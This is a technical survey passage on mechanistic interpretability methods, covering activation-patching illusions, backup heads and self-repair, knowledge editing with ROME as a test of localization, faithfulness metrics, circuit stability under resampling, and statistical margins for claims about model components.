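Patching one neuron is an intermediate case. The neuron takes a value it has in an ordinary run, but the other neurons in the layer keep their values from a different prompt, as in the circle example. Grant and colleagues describe four neurons with output weights 1, −1, ½ and ½, in which the first two always cancel. Their values are (1, 1, 1, 1) on one prompt and (3, 3, −1, −1) on another. Patching the second neuron from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the output from 1 to −1, the second prompt's output, even though the first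 two neurons never affect the output in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Patching a single neuron is also much less likely to produce an illusion than patching a direction chosen by training from thousands of dimensions.

Whole components still have to combine with their bypass. In the earlier squaring example, the sum M + B is 0 or 2 in the ordinary runs but 1 when only one part is patched, so a later neuron that responds only to sums near 1 would be active only in the patched run. The residual stream at one token has no bypass at that token, but later heads can still combine it with other tokens from the other prompt. (Gaussian noise is different again, since the input is off-distribution before any patch.)

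A useful check on a trained direction is to patch the whole component at the same place. If the direction has a large effect and the component has almost none, as in GPT-2's layer 8, that is a warning sign. A somewhat larger effect from the direction is weaker evidence of a problem, because the rest of the component may carry information that counteracts it. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* also cautions that comparing effect sizes can't establish whether the direction is the one the network uses for the variable.

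Grant and colleagues suggest checking which neurons become active, which is more direct for both whole components and parts of them. A researcher can record the neurons downstream of the patch in the clean, corrupted and patched runs and look for any that are active only in the patched run. If holding those neurons at their ordinary values removes the patch's effect, the patch was working through a route that neither prompt uses.

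## Components that patching misses

A patch that works through an unused route makes a component look more important than it is. But patching a component that helps produce a behavior can have little or no effect, so a small effect doesn't show that the component plays no part in the behavior.

Mueller traces this error to the definition of causation that patching relies on, in which A causes B if B would have been different without A. This definition is known to fail in certain everyday situations, and he argues that the same kind of situation occurs in neural networks.

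### Three small networks

The output of each network below is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

In overdetermination, two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time makes neither look like a cause. Similarly, suppose a network has neurons P and Q that are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and its output is P + Q, capped at 1. Noising either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, but noising both lowers it to 0.

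The cap can also be gradual. Suppose the output is 0.12 with neither neuron active, 0.88 with one and 1.00 with both. Removing one neuron then lowers the output by 0.12, or 14% of the total effect. A researcher who keeps only components with at least 20% of the total effect would discard both.

In preemption, a backup acts only when the main cause fails. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it without her. In a network, suppose component P supplies the answer and T signals that the task calls for one. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The backup is Q = T × (1 − P), and the output is P + Q. Q is therefore 0 in both runs, and only removing P from the clean run makes it 1.

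Effects can also fail to carry through a chain, which Mueller calls non-transitivity. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a network, let A and D be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, let B copy A, and let the output be D + B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, but changing A doesn't change the output because its effect through B cancels its direct effect.

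| Network | Component | Clean value | Corrupted value | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | P or Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption | Main component P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption | Backup Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-transitivity | Upstream component A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-transitivity | Intermediate component B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing noising with denoising is enough to reveal the overdetermined pair. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too. That works for the main component but not for a fully dormant backup. The backup Q is 0 in both runs, so patching it in either direction changes nothing.

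Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as removing active ones. For a dormant backup, the injected value must come from a run in which the main component is missing, because neither ordinary run contains that value. He also writes that simple ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup, but that holds only if the backup is incomplete. For example, if the backup Q supplied 0.7 instead of 1, noising the main component P would lower the output by 0.3.

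For the upstream component A, the remedy is instead to measure its effect on B rather than on the output. Mueller traced the next-item feature in Pythia 70M this way, using the feature's own activation as the metric. An earlier circuit had included the feature but nothing that fed into it. Path patching from A to B would serve the same purpose. Mueller warns, though, that including every such local influence soon makes a circuit too large to understand.

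### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The evidence for preemption in language models comes mostly from ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many prompts (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). Resample ablation is noising with a corrupted prompt that is unrelated to the clean one.

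Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated all three at once and expected GPT-2 small to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers ablated, they searched again for heads that directly affect the output and labeled the eight strongest as backups.

These eight heads behave differently from one another in ordinary runs. Four act much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups arose because of dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

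In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal with their own prompts, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Adding up single-head results would therefore underestimate this group's effect by almost half.

There is less evidence for true overdetermination, which nobody had demonstrated in a large language model when Mueller wrote in 2024. He noted that components with similar functions usually add to one another's effects, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The two MLP layers that partly compensate for each other in the Greater-Than task fit this description.

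### The Hydra effect and the figure of 70%

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They resample-ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Before and after each ablation, they computed every layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.

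"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that after attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. The paper also reports that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the top answer in ordinary runs, which it calls erasure, and that they do so less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing.

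Heimersheim and Nanda summarize the result by saying that if a component adds X to the logits, its backup makes up about 0.7X. The original claim covers only whole attention layers in the middle of the network, where compensation is strongest. Further up the network, the MLP layers account for more of the response, and at layer 23 they account for almost all of it. The 70% also includes the reduction in erasure, so it doesn't mean that other components replaced 70% of the lost contribution.

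If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit and later layers restore 1.4 when it is ablated, the measured effect is 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the remaining effect is usually still large enough to notice. The more serious risk is ranking components wrongly, because a component with an uncompensated effect of 0.8 would rank above this layer even though it contributes less.

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout, which would reward robustness as dropout does, but they did not test this.

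### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

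For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Later components compensated for little of the removed head's effect on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Adjusting a patching result by a fixed percentage therefore can't correct for self-repair.

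Some self-repair requires no change in any other head or MLP layer. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains is amplified:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

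If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Self-repair is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect, even though no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but advise treating this figure as a rough indication.

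The size of this artifact depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor at its original value.

Individual neurons can also erase part of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most important neuron often offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

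### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are already active in ordinary runs, rather than waiting for a failure as the word "backup" suggests. In their account, these components oppose the signal that the researcher later removes, so removing it leaves them with nothing to oppose.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing this signal, they moved it in steps from its clean value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and they fitted a straight line:

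contribution = own + γλ

If "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the clean run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1.5 when the signal is fully reversed. A researcher who compared only the clean run with the midpoint would see the component go from harmful to helpful and might conclude that it had switched on.

Of the 81 testable components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

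This is good evidence against a sudden switch for the components Ahmad and colleagues tested. They chose those components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The lines also no longer fit once the signal is pushed beyond full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated when they removed whole heads on ordinary text.

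Patching can show a component as harmful when that component pushes against the answer in the clean run, as backup head 11.2 does in the IOI circuit until the name movers are removed. Patching can't detect components that contribute nothing in either run, though a model may contain them.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, on almost every token, the vector a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point partly against the one added by the layer before. When they removed the earlier layer's vector, the next layer's output could instead point the same way as the removed vector, most clearly in early layers. They caution that this compensation may have a different cause from the opposition. The opposition can't explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 didn't show it.

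Rushing and Nanda explain those backups differently. A signal that a name is needed may stay in the residual stream until some head supplies one. In their test, backup heads began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The same heads sometimes move names in ordinary runs on more varied text, so trying other prompts can reveal a backup without removing anything.

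### Redundancy between parallel residual streams

Most of this work assumes a single residual stream. In a model with hyper-connections, several streams run in parallel and each layer mixes them, so one stream could in principle replace another. Peng and colleagues tested this in their 781-million-parameter model, which has four streams. At each layer, they set two streams to zero, then restored one of them and measured how much of the resulting KL divergence disappeared.

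With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 alone recovered 81% and restoring stream 2 alone recovered 75%, so they conclude that the two are largely redundant. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 alone recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 alone recovered 67%, which they interpret as the two working together but contributing unequally.

These figures are hard to interpret because the metric, KL divergence, grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. If two streams shifted the logits equally and in the same direction, with no redundancy, restoring either one would halve the shift and reduce the divergence by 75%. This calculation is only approximate, since setting two streams to zero is not a small change, but it suggests that recoveries of this size are weak evidence that one stream can do the other's job. Repeating the experiment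 with logit differences would help settle the question.

### Repeating the sweep

The search that found the IOI backups can be turned into a general procedure. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model, remove a known set of important heads, and repeat the measurement on the remaining heads. They then rank these heads by how much their effects grew. Ablating an idle head has no effect in either round, while ablating a dormant backup has an effect only in the second.

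They also prove that no score computed for single components in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an idle head. The two can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same lack of effect when removed, so better gradient estimates don't help.

With the three name movers removed, the ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single-head ablation. Ranking heads only by their effects after the removal gave 0.758, because that ranking also includes heads that were important all along. The list still needs checking by hand because its average precision, which measures how well the backups are concentrated at the top, was 0.557 out of 1.

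To test whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to make others look important, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

The high score is partly expected, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the eight backups by removing the same three heads. In an experiment that depends less on those labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the heads selected by their ranking at the values from the intact run. The logit difference fell sharply, which shows that changes in those heads had been keeping it up. In eight other models, heads chosen by this method also completed partial circuits better than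 random sets of the same size.

### The number of groups to test

A repeated sweep requires the researcher to know which components to remove first. Without that knowledge, only testing every combination is guaranteed to find every redundant group. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. With 100 prompt pairs, testing all the triples would take almost 49 million patched runs.

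| Search | Patched runs per prompt pair | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 | Dormant backups and overdetermined causes |
| Each head alone, then again after removing the top three | 285 | Backups for any other heads |
| Greedy search for a group of ten | 1,395 | Groups in which no single removal has an effect |
| All pairs | 10,296 | Redundancy among three or more heads |
| All triples | 487,344 | Redundancy among four or more heads |

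A greedy search removes the head with the largest effect, then the head with the largest effect once the first is gone, and so on. Mueller considers this a reasonable compromise. It handles an incomplete backup well, because the main component still has some effect and the search removes it early. In a perfectly overdetermined pair, neither head has any effect at the start, so the search has no basis for choosing either. Adding a denoising sweep can reveal such pairs and takes another 144 runs.

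Random groups rarely contain the right combination. For example, a random set of ten heads includes a given pair about once in 229 draws. Removing much larger groups improves the odds, but it moves the model further from its ordinary states and makes the result harder to attribute to particular heads.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two logit differences. A large gap means that the full model has components that the circuit leaves out. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A greedy search for the largest gap then found groups that produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these groups mixed heads from several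 classes, so a researcher who removed only groups that made sense in advance would not have tested them.

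## Testing a localization before relying on it

Researchers often localize a behavior because they want to change it. Meng and colleagues traced facts to middle MLP layers and then edited weights there. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit, so editing is a practical test of a localization.

### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues' editing method is called rank-one model editing (ROME). It changes one matrix W in one MLP layer, which turns the layer's neuron activations into its output. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Let k be the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and let v be an output vector, found by optimization, that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

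W′ = W + (v − Wk)dᵀ / (dᵀk), with d = C⁻¹k

where C describes how the neuron activations vary together across a large body of text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now produces the desired output for this subject. For another subject with activations k′, the output shifts by dᵀk′/dᵀk times the same amount. If that ratio is 0.05, the other subject receives 5% of the change. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

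### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used traces averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. But the strongest layer differs between facts, so an edit should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

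For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. They also restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the highest normalized recovery at any token as the tracing effect. To measure an edit's success, they used the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

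At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8%.

The ROME result alone is weaker evidence than it appears from these percentages. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. With scores this uniformly high, there is little variation to predict from the traces, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others.

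Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods. MEMIT spreads a ROME-style change over several layers, and the other two fine-tune the weights of one layer or of five adjacent layers while limiting how far each weight can move. They then varied the goal of the edit to bring it closer to what tracing measures. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five goals were:

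- Error injection: make the model answer "Sweden". This is the original editing problem.
- Tracing reversal: make it give the answer that it gives when noise has corrupted the university's name.
- Fact erasure: lower the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification: raise the probability of "Spain".
- Fact forcing: make it answer "Spain" even when noise has corrupted the name.

Across these goals and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left far more for the traces to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. This is the more convincing evidence, because near-perfect scores can't account for the small gain.

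The traces helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, which uses the same noisy input and the same target as causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose the layer. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other window sizes, and when the researchers localized facts by setting activations to zero.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing measures where a forward pass carries information about a fact, which may have little to do with where changing the weights best alters the answer. They still see value in tracing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. But a successful edit at a traced layer is weak evidence for the trace if edits at other layers also succeed.

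### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information about a fact builds up over many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a large enough change at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. Many layers could then store a given fact, although only some of them do. The researchers find this explanation somewhat surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

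An edit can also work through a dormant pathway, one that carries no signal in ordinary runs, because the edit is optimized to produce the desired answer through whichever pathway works.

Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much a successful edit proves about localization in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then computed a "truthful" direction from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and added it to those heads' outputs.

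With this edit, the selected heads improved the model's answers much more than 16 random sets of 16 heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This is weaker evidence that the selected heads handle truthfulness than it seems, because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the direction to add. A head with a poor probe may also get a noisy direction, so the edit could fail at that head even if a better edit would succeed.

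Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Edits at the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as edits across all the heads, but edits at random sets of heads often worked equally well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full set, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

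The trained edits were less local than they sound. In each edited layer, they added this vector to the residual stream:

(a · o) × Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

Here b_h is the direction added at head h, and W_h converts it into a change in the residual stream. The vector o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and training did not restrict a to the chosen heads. The strength of an edit at one head could therefore depend on the outputs of the other 31, which helps explain why edits at so many different heads worked.

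The result with trained edits shows that anyone who cites an intervention as evidence for a location should try the same intervention elsewhere, with the same amount of optimization. It doesn't show that patching random heads would work as well, because ordinary patching inserts an activation from another run, which allows much less freedom than training a vector to produce the answer.

### Keeping the located set and replacing the rest

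A more direct check is to keep the located components and replace everything else. If the model still performs the task, the located set is faithful to the full model. For a task scored by logit difference,

faithfulness = logit difference with the rest replaced / logit difference of the full model × 100%

If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the located set keeps 3.0, the set's faithfulness is 75%. The whole network always scores 100%, so the score means little unless the size of the set is also known.

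*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* distinguishes four tests, depending on the starting run and on which components the researcher replaces.

| Starting run | Replace | Result if the located set does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The located set, with corrupted activations | The right answer disappears |
| Corrupted | The located set, with clean activations | The right answer returns |
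| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted activations | The right answer stays |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | The right answer stays absent |

The second and third tests can give different results. When the located set is restored in a corrupted run, components outside the set can still read its clean outputs and pass the signal on. Replacing everything outside the set in a clean run blocks those routes. The first test checks whether the set is necessary, but backup heads can take over and make it look unnecessary.

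The result also depends on whether the researcher replaces whole components or single connections between them. Suppose that in a proposed circuit, head A sends a signal to head B, which writes the answer. B adds 2 to the logit difference, but A also adds 1 directly, through a connection that the circuit omits. If we replace every component except A and B, the omitted connection still contributes, so the logit difference stays at 3 and faithfulness is 100%. If we replace every connection that the circuit omits, A's direct contribution disappears, so the logit difference falls to 2 and faithfulness to 67%.

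Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole attention heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares the test methods of seven earlier studies, and no two match in every respect. The methods differ in the size of the units, whether they replace components or connections, the replacement values, which tokens they patch, the direction of patching, and whether they replace the circuit or the rest of the model. The paper finds that small changes in these choices often change the faithfulness score considerably, both for the IOI circuit and for others.

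The replacement value determines what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with their averages over similar IOI prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right one. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the same circuit has a harder task.

A faithfulness score can change substantially with the intervention used to measure it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compares a small network for recognizing handwritten digits with simplified versions of it by swapping hidden activations between two images and checking whether the original and simplified networks still agree. One simplified version, which kept 256 of 512 hidden units, agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A faithfulness score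 should therefore always be reported with the intervention that produced it.

### Comparing the set with random ones

Suppose ten located heads have a faithfulness of 60%. That is impressive if random sets of ten heads usually reach 5%, but much less so if they usually reach 50%. The random sets should have the same number of heads in each layer as the located set, since late heads often affect the output more directly. If none of 99 random sets scores as high, the located set had a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first by luck, provided the researcher chose it using separate prompts.

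Unlike a high score alone, this comparison shows whether the location is special, but it doesn't show that the location is unique. Another set of ten heads could work equally well, but such sets may be too rare for 99 random draws to include one.

Benchmarks help researchers choose a search method. MIB (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables within activations. Attribution-based methods and methods that train a mask over the network did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. But DAS can find directions that affect the output through dormant pathways, so even a result from the best-ranked method needs to be checked.

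### How much the located set changes with the prompts

A circuit search usually averages each component's effect over many prompts and keeps the components whose average exceeds a cutoff. A different sample of prompts would give different averages and perhaps a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

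The effect of patching an individual connection in GPT-2 small varied across prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

These figures alone don't make the averages unreliable. An average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. But a network has thousands of connections, and many will have averages near the cutoff. Small errors can move many of these into or out of the circuit, even if the strongest connections stay in it.

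To test this, they created 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They searched for a circuit using each dataset and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

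| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 is close to that of the two circuits in the example, so a circuit found on one dataset may lose almost a third of its connections on a resampled one. The rows aren't fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. Circuits for that task in the instruction-tuned Llama had errors of about 0.75, so leaving it out probably makes the paraphrase row look better.

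Resampling disturbed the circuits more than new data did, which is also odd. Resampling imitates the variation between new datasets of the same size, so the two should give similar results. The datasets may have differed in size or variety.

Changing the search settings had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the Greater-Than task. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, so circuit error was no basis for choosing between them.

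The IOI results from the same model are less informative about stability. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. A search that returns poor circuits can be unstable simply because it hasn't found the mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. None of the three averages in the table reaches that level. The overlap index gives every connection the same weight, so a circuit can fail the test even if its most important connections stay the same. Reporting how often each component appears across the resamples would show which ones are stable.

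Resampling only measures variation within the prompts a researcher already has. If those prompts all come from 15 templates, every resampled prompt will too, so a researcher who wants to claim that the localization holds for other wording has to test it on prompts worded differently.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

A researcher who scans many components and reports the strongest is likely to overstate its effect. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect, but the measured effects vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each head's average over 100 prompts then has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 144 averages will typically be about 0.13, and a map of the results will seem to show that this head matters.

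The simplest remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, as Lu and colleagues did with experts. If there are too few prompts to split, the researcher can widen the margin of error to account for the search.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any score between 0 and 1. With n randomly drawn prompts, the measured average is within

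√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 1,000 prompts give a margin of 0.043.

This margin holds for one component chosen in advance. To cover the best of K candidates, the paper's simplest option is a Bonferroni correction, which replaces δ with δ/K. All K intervals then hold together with 95% confidence, so the interval for whichever component wins must hold as well. For 1,000 prompts and the heads of GPT-2 small, the formula gives these margins:

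| What the researcher searched | Number of candidates | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One head chosen in advance | 1 | 0.043 |
| Every single head | 144 | 0.066 |
| Every pair of heads | 10,296 | 0.080 |
| Every possible set of heads | 2¹⁴⁴ | 0.23 |

The margin grows slowly with K because K appears inside a logarithm. The last row covers any search for a set of heads, including one that adapts to each result, as long as the researcher scores the final set using the method planned at the start.

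Repeated checking causes a similar problem. If a researcher looks at the results after every prompt and stops when they are favorable, an ordinary interval is too narrow. Asiaee divides the total permitted error, δ, among all possible stopping points, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after n prompts. These shares add up to δ, so the intervals hold however often the researcher looks. The resulting margin is wider, about 0.095 after 1,000 prompts.

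A second method, which adapts to how much the scores vary, narrows the intervals. In GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the IOI logit difference. After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding method and 0.005 with the adaptive one. The adaptive method needed 110 prompts to establish that the three name movers recover at least 90%.

That result is precise, but the three heads don't fully account for the task, because their clean outputs already depend on the outputs of earlier heads.

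These intervals also require recoveries between 0 and 1, so Asiaee clips negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping can make a head appear to help when it has no effect on average. If a head has a recovery of 0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, its average is zero, but its average after clipping is 0.1. With enough prompts, the method would certify a positive recovery for this head. When scanning heads that may be harmful, rescaling the whole range of scores to fit between 0 and 1 is safer than clipping the negative ones.

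A narrow interval can rule out chance as the explanation for an effect on prompts like those tested, but, as Asiaee acknowledges, it can't show that the metric measures the right thing or that the proposed mechanism is correct.

### Claims that each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their experiments support. They use Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts causal questions into three levels. Evidence from one level is not enough on its own to answer questions at a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

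| Level | Question | Claim that an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer alters refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On a particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal |

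They place activation patching at the second level. A patching result therefore supports a claim about the average effect of an intervention on a set of prompts. It doesn't show that the component is the only mechanism, that the model needs it, or that the result extends to new kinds of prompt. They recommend using both denoising and noising as a practical step toward testing necessity.

The third level, which covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, is harder to apply to neural networks. Such a claim about a patient requires assumptions about unobserved causes. Joshi and colleagues say that a claim about a single run of a network similarly requires a structural model, which patching lacks.

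But a network's own computation can serve as that model. Asiaee describes a network as a causal model in which the input is the only outside cause and everything else follows from it. If we rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced, there are no unobserved causes to infer. If the network samples its words, we also have to reuse the same random numbers. Patching can therefore answer some counterfactual questions about activations on a single prompt.

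Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger for claims about concepts. Anyone can test the claim "with this vector in place of that one, the model would have refused" by running the experiment. The claim "if the model had not considered the request harmful, it would have complied" also requires evidence that the vector represents harmfulness and nothing else, which rerunning the network doesn't provide.

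They also examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. A typical case is describing a patching result as "the circuit" for a task.

This percentage is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original judgments, with some human checking. When seven language models, including Opus, classified the same claims using a fixed set of instructions, the share they flagged ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The paper also classifies the word "encodes" inconsistently, as a claim at the highest level in its instructions for annotators but at the lowest in its checklist for researchers. Naming the intervention, the metric and the prompts is clearer than using the word.

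### Auditing one claim

Suppose a researcher claims that "layer 12, head 3 causes toxic replies" in a model with 1,024 heads. The clean prompts were hostile questions about politics, and the corrupted prompts were civil questions about cooking. The researcher patched each head's output at the last prompt token from the hostile run into the civil run. The metric was the log probability of an insulting first word minus that of a polite one. Layer 12, head 3 had the highest normalized recovery, 0.40.

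The table lists the other explanations for this result. The last column gives the strongest claim the result would still support if a check confirmed the explanation in that row.

| Rival explanation | Check that would expose it | Wording if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The head carries topic | Patch between hostile and civil prompts on the same topic | "Patching head 12.3 transfers an effect of topic on the choice of first word" |
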